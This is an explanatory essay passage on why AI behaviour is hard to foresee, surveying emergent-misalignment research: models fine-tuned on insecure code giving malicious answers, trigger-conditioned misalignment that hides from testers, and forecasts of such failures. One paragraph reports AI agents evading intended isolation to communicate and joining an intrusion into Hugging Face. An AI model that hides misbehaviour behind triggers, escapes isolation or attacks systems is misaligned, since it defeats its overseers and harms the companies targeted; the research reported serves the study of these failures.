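Limiting what a model can write doesn't limit what happens next. Suppose a bank lets a model issue only instructions that consist of the word "transfer", an amount up to £500 and an account number. The set of possible instructions is fixed, and a simple program can check each one. But the format doesn't determine whether the account belongs to a supplier or a thief, and it doesn't stop the model from sending £5,000 in ten permitted instructions.

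The bank's designers could foresee the effects only if they knew what each instruction does in the world and what a sequence of instructions can do together, which depends on the tools and their surroundings. Layzell's evolutionary program could output only switch settings, but one of their effects was to create a radio.

About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 found a way to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

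### A model trained on insecure code

Researchers have measured one effect of training that designers failed to foresee. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small specialized dataset) to write insecure code. The models then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

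Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. Each paired a request for code with an answer that contained a security flaw, and the example didn't mention the flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned model gave clearly misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

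Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that models trained on secure code for the same requests showed no misalignment. Models trained on the same insecure code also showed none if the user had asked for it for educational purposes, so the code alone can't explain the effect. In another experiment, models learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. They were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so someone who tested them without knowing it would have found nothing wrong.

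The researchers found this by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. When they asked the fine-tuned model to rate itself, it gave its code 15 out of 100 for security and itself 40 out of 100 for alignment with human values. The alignment score led them to try other questions.

Before publication, AI safety researchers rated how surprising various experimental results would be. According to The Decoder, they rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans. This is better evidence than the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected, because it doesn't depend on what experimenters remember expecting. But it measures only what specialists expected at the time, not whether they could have worked out the results from what they knew.

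Fine-tuning only changed how likely the model was to produce each text it could already write. The designers knew the full set of texts the model could write but misjudged which ones it would rarely write.

### Competing explanations

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, argue that models learn many kinds of character from their original training text, and that narrow fine-tuning can strengthen a bad one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, then strengthened each one to see what it did. Of the ten with the most control over misalignment, they call the most powerful a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it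 in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

They also got the effect from incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and from reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so they take this result as a sign that the broad misbehaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

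Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents from a training collection for the source of similar features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. If they are right, much of the surprising output came from text that people had written and others had used to train the model, but nobody had connected those stories with insecure code.

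*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment by eroding a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that versions of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. When they rewrote training examples in a different format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code with the same content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also found that the internal direction associated with misalignment differs between datasets. When they removed the direction found in a model trained on insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became *more* misaligned.

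This is good evidence against a single evil persona that works the same way in every model. It is weaker evidence against persona features in general, since a model might have several and the training format might affect which ones training strengthens.

### How robust the effect is

To foresee emergent misalignment, designers also need to know when it happens, and studies differ a lot on this. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance.

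Repairs are just as hard to judge. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery at first, but traces most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once answer length was corrected for, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

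*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The model passed the standard tests, which didn't include prompts resembling the insecure code. When given such prompts, it still produced some misaligned answers.

The usual measure, a model's overall rate of misalignment, may also hide important differences. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested 8 models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways.

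### Forecasting misalignment before training

By 2026, several groups were trying to predict emergent misalignment without training the model first. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on test prompts before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

Li and colleagues averaged the original model's internal activity over the prompts in the fine-tuning data, then calculated how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the nearest prompts tended to get the most malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance rose. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

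This correlation somewhat overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. The distance predicts where a model will misbehave if the training makes it misbehave at all, but not whether a new dataset will have that effect.

Chen and colleagues studied this second problem. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. They then had a forecaster estimate, without seeing the trained model, whether a given dataset would noticeably increase a given failure in a given model. They tested the forecaster on datasets and models held out of its training, including the five most capable models.

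Leading language models did about as well as guessing when Chen and colleagues simply asked them to forecast whether a failure would appear. On a test set where half the failures appeared and half didn't, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0%.

Their own forecaster combined four signals:

1. how often the failure had appeared in earlier training runs
2. how coherently the new dataset pushes a model towards it
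3. how broadly the dataset pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind
4. how often the model already chose the bad answer before training

A language model read the dataset to supply the second and third signals, and a simple statistical formula weighted all four. This forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it didn't, it rated the failure as more likely in the first case about 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the best language model asked directly.

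A year and a half later, part of what surprised specialists in early 2025 could be predicted from the data, though far from reliably. The forecasts concern how often a model misbehaves, and nobody can use them to predict a particular answer. Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning (training on written examples) with datasets of 1,000 examples.

They also used the signals to remove suspicious examples from an ordinary chat dataset. In the tests with four fixed answers, this reduced the misalignment that training added in all four models they tried. They also tested GPT-4.1 in open conversations, where the model can write anything, and the improvement there was within the margin of error. They suggest this may be because the forecaster had learned from the fixed-answer tests, and what it learned may not carry over to open conversations.
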